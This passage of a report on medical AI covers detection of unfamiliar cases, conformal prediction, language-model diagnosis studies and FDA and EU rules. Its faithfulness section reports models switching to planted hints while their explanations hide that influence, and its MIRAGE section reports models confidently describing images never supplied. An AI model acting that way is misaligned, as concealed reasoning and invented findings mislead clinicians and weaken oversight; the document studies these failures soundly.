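| 99% | 99% | 99% | 0 |

The average is 50% in the top two rows, but only the disagreement in the middle row suggests an unfamiliar lesion. In the top row both networks give an ambiguous result, which also happens with familiar diseases. The method misses an unlisted disease if both networks classify it as melanoma, as in the bottom row, because their outputs agree. Networks trained on the same images often make the same mistakes.

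In their ensembles, Roy and colleagues instead averaged each network's estimate of how likely the case was to be unfamiliar. The five networks started from pretrained weights except in their final layers, which started at random, so the networks were much alike. The best ensemble combined three networks pretrained on everyday photographs with two pretrained on unlabelled skin images.

### Learning from other rare diseases

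That estimate came from extra classes, an idea related to the "none of these" class in the potassium example. Roy and colleagues had 1,111 training cases of 68 rare conditions, none of which were among the 65 in the test. A single extra class has to cover conditions that look nothing like one another. They therefore gave each rare condition its own class and added up the probabilities:

$$P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{68} p_k(x)$$

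Adding a small penalty for confusing the common group with the rare group raised the detection AUC a little further. When the penalty was as large as the ordinary error, accuracy on familiar cases fell to 50.5%.

The AUC also rose with the number of rare conditions in training, from 0.731 with 17 to 0.774 with 34, 0.787 with 51 and 0.794 with all 68, so adding more might have raised it further. The best ensemble reached 0.892 for conditions that can kill or cause permanent harm and 0.943 for the darkest skin types, but these figures come from only 64 and 46 cases.

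This method can still miss a rare disease that looks like a common one. Its training covered only rare skin diseases, so it did not prepare the method for images from a new camera or images with pen marks.

### Other kinds of image

Detection is much easier when the image shows the wrong subject altogether. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical software company VUNO, compared two programs that separate ordinary photographs of the retina from other images, such as chest X-rays and skin photographs. One was a neural network with 18 layers. The other measured 39 simple properties, such as whether the picture was round and had dark corners, and passed them to a set of decision trees.

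The simpler program and the network both had an AUC of 1.000. At the lowest resolution, the program took 31 milliseconds per image and the network took 183 on the same kind of processor, so there is little reason to use the network. But the training data for both included non-retinal images, among them the kinds used in the outside test, skin and endoscopy pictures. A photograph of a retina with an unlisted disease is as round as any other retinal photograph and has the same dark corners, so the simpler program would let it through, as the image-quality gate in eye screening would.

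Pathology has the same gap between easy and hard tests. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* that early studies mostly tested whether detectors could tell very different tissues apart, such as prostate cancer and healthy colon. Their detector compares a new slide with a written description and one example slide of each listed diagnosis, and flags the new slide if it resembles none of them. They report that the detector beat 40 other methods on more than 14,700 slides, including rare and closely related diseases.

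### Conformal prediction

All these detectors need a threshold, and none of them by itself says how often the network will be right. Conformal prediction replaces the single diagnosis with a short list and guarantees how often the list contains the right one. Suppose the hospital wants 90%. It takes *n* calibration patients, whose diagnoses it knows and whom the developers did not use in training. For each one, the program subtracts the probability of the true diagnosis from 1. It then sorts the results and takes the one in position *k*:

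$$k = \lceil 0.9\,(n+1) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call that value *q*. For a new patient, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − q. With 99 calibration patients, *k* is 90. If *q* turns out to be 0.85, a patient with probabilities of 60% for melanoma, 30% for a mole and 10% for keratosis gets the list "melanoma or mole".

If the new patient is drawn in the same way as the calibration patients, that patient's value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so the chance that it is in one of the first 90 is at least 90%. This guarantee holds even if the network is bad, though a bad network will produce long lists.

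The guarantee no longer holds when new patients come from a different population than the calibration patients. Suppose every calibration patient had a disease the network can list, but 20% of the clinic's patients do not. No list can contain the right diagnosis for that 20%, so the lists include the right diagnosis for only 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, of patients. A list that misses the diagnosis can also look normal. In the three-disease example, the fungal infection would get a list containing only melanoma.

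Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all patients. If 95% of patients have light skin and their lists are right 91% of the time, while the lists for everyone else are right only 71% of the time, the overall figure is still 90%. A hospital can calibrate each group separately, but it needs enough patients in each.

The same ranking can set a detector's threshold. If the program flags any patient whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds the 90th smallest of 99 calibration distances, it will falsely flag about 10% of familiar patients, as long as the images keep coming from the same source. This threshold does not guarantee that the program will catch any particular share of unfamiliar patients.

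### How many alarms are true

A false-alarm rate of 10% can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images are unfamiliar and the detector catches 80% of them. It then correctly flags 16 unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 familiar ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Familiar | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

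Only 14% of the 114 alarms are correct, and 4 unfamiliar images still get an ordinary diagnosis. A stricter threshold might cut false alarms to 1% of familiar images but catch only half of the unfamiliar ones. The program would then flag about 20 images, half of them correctly, and miss 10 unfamiliar ones.

The same detector's alarms are correct more often where unfamiliar diseases are common. If 200 of the 1,000 images are unfamiliar, roughly the share in the collection that Roy and colleagues drew on, it flags 240 images, two-thirds of them correctly, and misses 40 unfamiliar ones. The detection AUC is the same in both clinics, so a hospital cannot predict from a published AUC how many alarms to expect.

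### An odd image or a wrong answer

Some of the 98 false alarms may be useful, because a network also makes mistakes on familiar diseases. Roy and colleagues' best ensemble named the right condition in 76.3% of familiar cases. In the clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients have unfamiliar diseases, it would misdiagnose all 200 and roughly 190 of the other 800. A perfect detector of unfamiliar diseases would not catch those 190 errors. A network can also be right about unfamiliar inputs, as when the intensive-care network worked as well at the new hospitals as at its own.

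Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, showed that the best detector for one purpose can be the wrong choice for another. They trained networks on ultrasound images of fetuses. The main task was to classify each image as showing the abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest, and the other three were to identify the scanner, the type of image and the mother's weight group. They trained five networks for each combination of task and uncertainty measure, which with four tasks and eight measures made 160 networks.

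The scanner networks were the best with almost every method at detecting images from another site or from less advanced scanners in Africa. The body-part networks were best at detecting unfamiliar views from the original source. The researchers then let the main network abstain when uncertainty was high, and measured its accuracy on the rest of the images. In this test, the uncertainty of the body-part networks generally worked better than that of the scanner networks, even on images from other scanners. A scanner network responds to texture and noise, which may be unusual even in an image that the main network gets right.

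Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found a similar split with everyday photographs. Simple scores based on class probabilities were best at catching errors on familiar kinds of image. For unfamiliar images, the best method depended on the network's design and how much the images differed from the training data. They cite two medical comparisons that fit this pattern. In OpenMIBOOD, a 2025 benchmark for detecting unfamiliar medical images, methods based on internal features did best. In a study of several kinds of failure, no method did better across all of them than using the highest class probability as the score.

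Wong and colleagues recommend choosing a method to suit the hospital's purpose. A hospital needs a detector of unusual images if it wants to know when its images have changed, perhaps so it can retrain the network. If it wants the network to pass doubtful cases to a doctor, it should test how accurate the network is on the remaining cases and how many cases the doctor has to read.

Roy and colleagues attempted the second kind of test by assigning a penalty of 1 to a wrong diagnosis and 0.5 to abstaining on a familiar disease. The total penalty was lowest when their best ensemble flagged 92% of the unfamiliar cases. But 44% of the cases in that test were unfamiliar. In a clinic where only 2% are, the same threshold would send the doctor mostly familiar cases, and a threshold that flagged fewer cases would probably give a lower total. The penalty is also the same for missing a melanoma as for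 missing a rash.

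## Language models that diagnose and explain themselves

A language model can take in a case described in ordinary words, often with images, and write out a diagnosis and its reasons. This seems to solve both problems, since a doctor can read the reasons and the model can name any disease, unlike the skin-lesion networks, which choose from a fixed list.

Each fragment of text that a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Developers commonly have it write its reasoning before its answer. If *x* is the case, *r* the reasoning and *a* the diagnosis, the probability of getting both is

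$$P(r, a \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\; P(a \mid x, r)$$

The last factor depends on both the case and the reasoning. Suppose two models write the same sound reasoning about a patient with fever, headache and a stiff neck. A researcher then replaces it with reasoning that omits the stiff neck.

| Reasoning before the answer | Model A, probability of meningitis | Model B, probability of meningitis |
|---|---|---|
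| The model's own | 90% | 90% |
| Altered, without the stiff neck | 30% | 90% |

Model A's answer depends on its written reasoning, whereas Model B's comes directly from the case and would be the same whatever reasoning it wrote. A doctor cannot tell the models apart by reading their original outputs, as with the two networks that produced the same heat map.

### Hard cases from a medical journal

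*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each case, a doctor or program starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name a diagnosis. One language model holds the full case and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If a requested test isn't in the published case, this model makes up a plausible result. Another model grades the diagnosis, and each test adds its US price to the total cost.

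MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes an existing language model play five roles. Three of the roles are to keep a ranked list of diagnoses, to argue against the leading one, and to object to expensive tests. For comparison, 21 general doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked on the 56 newest cases.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
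|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The models' figures cover all 304 cases, but the models tended to do better on the newest 56. Most of those 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results. OpenAI's o3 achieved most of the lead over the doctors on its own, and adding MAI-DxO mainly saved money.

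The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. Nori and colleagues asked them not to use search engines or other online sources, because the cases are published online. The journal also picks cases for their difficulty, and a general doctor would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the study cannot show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one.

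### Real patients in Boston

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a Google chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. They had 100 adults chat with it up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it. The patient's own doctor then received the transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

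Ninety-eight patients kept their appointments. Eight weeks later, three doctors determined each patient's final diagnosis from the records. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one, or something very close, for 88 patients (90%). That diagnosis was in the top three for 73 patients and first for 55 (56%). Doctors who did not know which lists came from AMIE rated its lists about as highly as those of the patients' own doctors, but they rated the human doctors' treatment plans as more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

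These results probably overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it depended on the judgement of a doctor who may have read AMIE's list beforehand. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in this group, possibly because the list influenced the doctors or because these complaints were simpler. The doctors' possible exposure to AMIE's list also makes the comparison with their own lists hard to interpret.

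None of the conversations had to be stopped. But if 3% of such conversations needed stopping, there would be about a 5% chance that a study of 100 included none of them. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the version published in *The Lancet* includes one hallucination (a false statement by the model) and five cases in which supervisors added a clarification. The preprint describes an error in which AMIE placed a past operation in the future.

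The study excluded emergencies, pregnant women, mental health complaints and people whose main language was not English. Patients also needed a computer and tended to be younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* reports that doctors read the transcript before 44 visits and found it helped them prepare for 33. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients were better off. Portfolio's *Meglepő klinikai vizsgálat* (2026) reports that Google has since begun a nationwide American trial comparing AI-supported visits with ordinary ones.

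### Doctors and patients who consult a model

A language model that diagnoses well on its own may not help doctors much. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it, so the doctors with access would have scored much higher if they had copied its answers.

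*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both of the effects in its title. Jabbour and colleagues had similarly found that sound models helped clinicians and biased ones misled them. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the results of the early randomised trials as divergent.

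Training on a wide range of text should make language models most useful for rare diseases, which a doctor may never have seen. But the studies are often too small to detect modest benefits. The trial in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) was planned around 35 doctors per group, enough to detect a difference of 16 percentage points but not a difference of 5 points.

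The best evidence on people without medical training comes from a randomised study of 2,400 adults in China, which Okaz's *دراسة حديثة* describes. The participants answered questions about invented patients. Some used LungDiag, a chatbot that combines GPT-4o with specialist knowledge of lung disease, and the others used an ordinary web search.

| | With LungDiag | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 81.2% | 54.5% |
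| Correct level of care | 53.4% | 47.1% |
| Urgent cases recognised | 85.6% | 80.9% |
| Non-urgent cases recognised | 62.1% | 56.0% |

LungDiag helped people name the disease much more than it helped them decide how soon to see a doctor. For someone ill at home, that decision often matters more. Real patients also have to describe their own symptoms, and they may leave out something important.

### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

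Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Both faithful and unfaithful explanations can accompany a right or wrong diagnosis.

To test this, researchers can plant a hint. They first ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask it again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it:

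$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all answers that switched to the hint}}$$

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether 12 models with publicly available weights acknowledge hints that change their answers, using 498 general-knowledge and science questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of about 36,000 attempts. Depending on the model, the hint was acknowledged in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases. Tests in 2025 had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

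The rate also depends on the classification method and the text examined. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Many models write a long "thinking" passage before the answer that the user sees. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the thinking passages acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the visible answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence but suppress it in the answer. A simpler possible explanation is that longer texts are more likely to contain a keyword. Either way, a doctor who sees only the final answer will often miss the hint's influence.

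In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a medical version of the test on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Their hint stated outright that a particular wrong option was correct.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Fall in accuracy, percentage points | 65 | 69 | 74 |
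| Explanation mentioned the hint | almost never | 51% | almost never |

Following the hint can make sense, because a model may treat the line as information from someone who has the answer key. The bigger concern is an explanation that gives only medical reasons for an answer that came from the hint. In a hospital, the hint could be a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter. The model might repeat it with arguments that look new, and the doctor would then mistake one opinion for two. Claude acknowledged the hint more often, but this did not make it more resistant to the hint. A subtler cue had almost no effect on the models. When the correct answer to every example question was option B, they wrongly chose B for the test question only 1% or 2% of the time. These are 2025 models, and their successors may do better.

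Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers depended on the evidence they cited. Each model listed up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which the researchers took as a sign that much of the reasoning was added after the model had reached its answer.

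That conclusion is weaker than it looks because, as the researchers acknowledge, removing single steps cannot capture how steps work in combination. A doctor who uses a patient's fever, cough and crackles in one lung to diagnose pneumonia would still make that diagnosis if any one of them were missing, even though all three signs informed it.

They also report that removals corrected a larger share of wrong answers than the share of right answers they spoiled. Overall accuracy still fell slightly for all three models, because there were far more right answers to spoil. GPT-5 got 92 questions right and 8 wrong before any removal. Its published figures imply that a removal spoiled about 5% of the right answers (roughly five questions) and corrected about a third of the wrong ones (roughly three).

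Another test is to cut the model's reasoning short and ask for an answer. If the answer halfway through matches the final one, the model did not need the rest of the reasoning. *MamaReason* (2026) describes this method, which Lanham and colleagues used in 2023. They found that the effect of the reasoning on the answer varied widely between tasks. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites later work in which models settled on an answer early but continued to write reasoning.

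The problem also occurs without artificial hints and cuts. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that Arcuschin and colleagues found models making up reasoning after the fact in response to ordinary prompts, at rates that varied widely between models. The review calls faithfulness "the clearest gap" in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning.

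### The case for an argument one can check

Written reasoning may be useful even if it is not how the model reached its answer. Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, saw promise in having models reason the way doctors do. A doctor can check each step against the patient's record and medical knowledge. If the findings are real and the diagnosis follows from them, it doesn't matter how the model found the argument, just as a proof is valid even if its author guessed the result first. A doctor can't check a heat map this way because it contains no claims.

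*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* argues for grading a model's reasoning as well as its answer. Young cites a related argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can be highly informative for monitoring models for unsafe behaviour, even when it does not faithfully record how the model reached its answer.

This argument is strong when a doctor has one patient and can verify every step, but weaker when the explanation leaves something out. Suppose a model attributes a man's chest pain to acid reflux because the pain follows meals and eases with antacids. Both facts are true, but the model omits that the pain spreads to his left arm. Checking each sentence would reveal no error. The doctor has to reconsider the whole case to notice the omission, which loses much of the time saved.

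Patients are even less able to check a model's answers. Afolabi and colleagues asked five doctors and ten lay people to rate the three models' answers to 30 questions that people had posted online. The doctors' ratings differed clearly between models, while the lay raters scored all three about equally well.

A sound argument for one patient is also weak evidence of what the model will do for the next. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) found that models' reasoning was inconsistent across clinically similar cases. To predict a model's mistakes, a hospital needs to know what the model's answers depend on, and even a medically sound explanation can be misleading about this if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

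### Familiar questions with small changes

For the earlier networks, researchers could describe the training range, such as potassium levels up to 5.5. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text and rarely publish all of it, so an outsider usually cannot tell whether it included a particular case or one almost identical to it. One way around this is to test the model on cases published after its training data ended, as Nori and colleagues did. Another is to alter a familiar question slightly and see whether the model can still answer it.

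In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice for 68 of them.

| Model | Correct, original | Correct, altered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (93%) | 57 (84%) |
| o3-mini | 65 (96%) | 54 (79%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 42 (62%) |
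| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 (93%) | 40 (59%) |
| GPT-4o | 58 (85%) | 33 (49%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 (81%) | 29 (43%) |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. But the altered question is also harder, because one has to rule out all the other answers rather than just recognise the right one. Doctors might lose marks too, but the study did not test any. The large differences between models are more informative. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built for extended reasoning, lost the least, so current models may not show the steep falls seen in the other four.

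In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested newer models, including GPT-5, on questions with images. They selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image to answer. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%.

| GPT-5's score | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options in a new order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
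| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Without the image, GPT-5 still scored almost twice as high as guessing. Replacing the wrong options (bottom row) removed the whole advantage, which suggests that it came from the original set of options. The same set may have been in the model's training data. Question writers also tend to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, which can reveal which answer is right.

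The evidence about reordering is much weaker. With the new order, GPT-5 gave ten fewer correct answers out of 175 without the image and eight more with it. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. According to the study's summary, leading models change their answers under trivial changes to the prompt. But reordering did not clearly hurt the models' performance when they had the image.

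In another test, Gu and colleagues swapped the image in 40 questions for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They attribute the drop to reliance on memorised pairs of images and answers. However, a model that ignored the image would have kept giving the old answer and scored close to zero. GPT-5 chose the new answer about half the time, so it was using the image, though unreliably. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

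### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images, because it usually declined to answer. A hospital would want a model to decline, but newer models often answer anyway. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 200 questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models described details of the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that researchers commonly add in such tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

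The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, brain scan, heart tracing, tissue slide and skin photograph, 200 times each, without supplying any of the images. "Normal" was among the most common invented findings, but diseases together outnumbered it, and they included heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's photograph of a mole failed to upload, the model might report a cancer and describe its irregular border. The explanation would hide the fact that the input was out of range. A doctor could check it only by looking for the image and discovering that it was missing.

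Asadi and colleagues also gave four models six standard sets of image questions without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, and medical sets were the most affected. Guessing explains part of this. One of the medical sets consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guesses would be right half the time. A model that scores 70% with the images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing.

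They also took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the text of several hundred thousand chest X-ray questions. On new questions from the same collection, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. Guessing cannot explain those scores. The model had learned patterns in how the questions were written, a shortcut like the hospital markers on chest films, and these patterns could not help a patient.

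Asadi and colleagues propose discarding every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions in three sets. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 65.5% to 41.1% in a medical exam set and from 61.5% to 15.4% in a microscopy set. The microscopy score is below the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that the filter leaves mainly questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. The filter also removes many questions that models answer correctly by luck, since three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate about half of them. The researchers advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models involved.

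Ordinary software can easily catch a missing image by checking that the file has arrived before the model runs, but it is harder to tell whether the model used an image it received. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone cannot show this, and compares the model's answers with and without the image. If the answers match, the image may have made no difference, although the text may also have been enough for a sound diagnosis. Asadi and colleagues report that a heart-imaging system that makes such comparisons before answering stopped describing missing images altogether and remained as accurate as before.

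## What American and European rules ask of an opaque device

In the United States, software that suggests diagnoses to doctors can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, a doctor can independently review the basis for its suggestions. The European Union has no equivalent exemption, and its AI Act will require manufacturers of most diagnostic networks to make them transparent enough for hospitals to interpret the output. Neither system requires that anyone be able to read a network's weights. Both deal with patients unlike those in the training data mainly by making manufacturers state what the device is for.

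### The test of independent review

The American exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads it. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
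3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

A neural network can meet the fourth criterion even if nobody can follow its arithmetic. The FDA recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe the method, the data and the validation results in plain language. The output should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values, such as a temperature entered in Fahrenheit. The agency adds that it helps if a doctor can see how the software's logic applied to the patient.

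One of the guidance's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the radiologist's report and the rest of the patient's record. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA would regulate it as a device for three reasons. It does not adequately show the doctor which information it uses. It gives no details of how independent the validation data were, or of how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity. It also does not show which variables most influenced the recommendation.

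Better documents would fix the first two faults. Fixing the third would require explaining individual answers, and the guidance sets no standard for how accurate those explanations must be. A developer could supply Shapley values, but different ways of calculating them can give the same input different amounts of credit, as with the night-time blood test in the kidney example.

Even the simpler disclosures could have helped with the Pittsburgh pneumonia network. A doctor who read that all 14,199 patients had been in hospital might have asked whether the estimates held for patients treated at home. But only an explanation of the individual estimate could have shown that asthma was lowering a patient's predicted risk.

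The criterion assumes that doctors who can review the basis for a recommendation will do so. The FDA recognises that people tend to rely too much on automated advice, especially under time pressure, so it does not exempt software for critical, time-sensitive decisions. But the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' survey had no patient waiting, and biased models still misled them, even when heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

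### Why image networks are devices anyway

A network that analyses images fails the first criterion, however good the explanations it provides. The FDA counts pathology slides and skin photographs as medical images, as well as any other picture that software analyses for a medical purpose. Its examples of devices include a program that assesses skin lesions by their fractal dimension, a measure of how irregular a shape is. Such a program could be far easier to interpret than a neural network, but that does not exempt it.

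Whether software counts as a device depends partly on the form of its input. Software that works out a potassium level from a laboratory instrument's signal is a device, while software that reads "4.0 mmol/L" in a patient's record may be exempt. Software that uses a radiologist's report may also be exempt, but not if it uses the film itself. Repeated measurements can count as a pattern, and the FDA lists software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration as a device. DeepMind's kidney network, which forecast an urgent condition from records updated every six hours, would almost certainly be a device too.

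About three-quarters of the devices on the FDA's list are in radiology, so the independent review test matters mostly for networks that use health records and for language models.

### What changed in 2026

The January 2026 guidance replaced a stricter version from 2022. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb warned that the old version could discourage developers from adding low-risk AI to health records. The new version relaxes the third criterion. According to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, software that gives a single specific answer still fails that criterion. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria.

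| Device rules not enforced | Still under FDA oversight |
|---|---|
| Risk of a future heart or circulatory event, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same risk over the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death in hospital, from near real-time measurements |
| Possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | A definitive diagnosis from images or heart tracings |

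The top two rows differ in how much time a doctor has to review the answer. As a result, the forecasts that take longest to check receive the least supervision.

The bottom row could help makers of language models for doctors, but the models may still fail the fourth criterion. Developers rarely publish enough about the training text for a doctor to judge whether it suits the patient, and the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. Software that advises patients directly is a device even if it meets that criterion, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

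### Intended use as a legal definition of range

A manufacturer that applies for authorisation must state the device's intended use (its general purpose) and its indications for use (the conditions, patients and settings it is meant for). Sandalow and colleagues explain that the FDA then reviews whether the device is safe and effective for the stated use. Together, these statements act as a legal but much coarser version of the training range. The table applies a typical statement to cases like those in earlier sections.

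| Case | Within the stated use? | Well covered in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care patient with a potassium of 8.0 | Yes | No |
| Collapsed lung without a chest drain | Yes | Poorly |
| Mammogram taken after a software upgrade | Yes, if the statement names only the machine | No |
| Child's X-ray, read by a network for adults | No | No |

Only the last case falls outside the stated use. The statement mainly restricts the manufacturer, because American law generally leaves doctors free to use a device on other patients. A company can avoid FDA review by making no medical claims, and Sandalow and colleagues note that some developers design their products this way.

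Generative AI makes the idea even harder to apply, because a chatbot accepts almost any question. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments, due by 19 October, on how to regulate such devices. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering an evaluation like the one doctors undergo for their credentials. The agency may also accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

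The FDA published broader draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025, a 67-page document that covers a device from design to use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). Under the draft, labels would state that the device uses AI and list its inputs and outputs, its performance, and any known risks or sources of bias. These facts describe the whole model, so they help a hospital choose a device more than they help a doctor judge one answer.

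The guidance still appears to be a draft. In early 2026, an FDA list of priorities put it on the "B-list", the lower-priority group of documents to finalise. Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that AI is again among the agency's priorities, for the 2027 fiscal year.

### Change plans

A manufacturer that changes an authorised device often needs a new FDA review. Since a law of 2022, it can avoid this for changes that it described in advance in a predetermined change control plan. The agency set out what a plan should contain in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final. A plan has three parts, shown here with an invented example for a breast-screening network:

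- The description of modifications says what may change. The company may reset the recall threshold after an upgrade to a mammography machine.
- The modification protocol says how the company will make and test the change. It will collect 10,000 local screens, including 200 from women with cancer, and require a sensitivity of at least 88%.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks, such as extra false alarms, and says how the company will deal with them.

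Under such a plan, a company could have reset the threshold in Grampian without another review. Every change has to keep the device at least as safe and effective and stay within its intended use, so a plan for a device that detects diabetic retinopathy could not add glaucoma.

The test in the protocol could also easily miss a small loss of sensitivity, because with 200 cancers the measured sensitivity would typically be off by about two percentage points. If the plan allows retraining, the new network may match the old one on this test and still behave differently at other hospitals, as the kidney networks did. A good protocol would therefore include tests on data from elsewhere. A plan also covers only the manufacturer's own changes. If another company upgrades the scanner, the plan can help only after somebody notices.

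### European rules

The EU regulates diagnostic software under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Manufacturers must define the software's intended purpose, support it with a clinical evaluation, and keep collecting data after sale. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it. The regulation does not specifically require an explanation of the software's answers.

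The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including medical devices that need an independent assessment. Three of its articles deal most directly with opacity.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Does it cover diagnostic devices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Manufacturer | A system clear enough for users to interpret its output, with instructions on its accuracy, limits and input data | Yes |
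| 14, human oversight | Manufacturer | A design that lets people notice anomalies, resist over-reliance, and override or stop the system | Yes |
| 86, explanation | Organisation using the system | A clear account of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, for the person affected | Only if the device also has a use listed in Annex III |

Article 13 does not require an interpretable model, which puts it closer to London's position than to Rudin's. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a manufacturer can probably comply by documenting a black box thoroughly.

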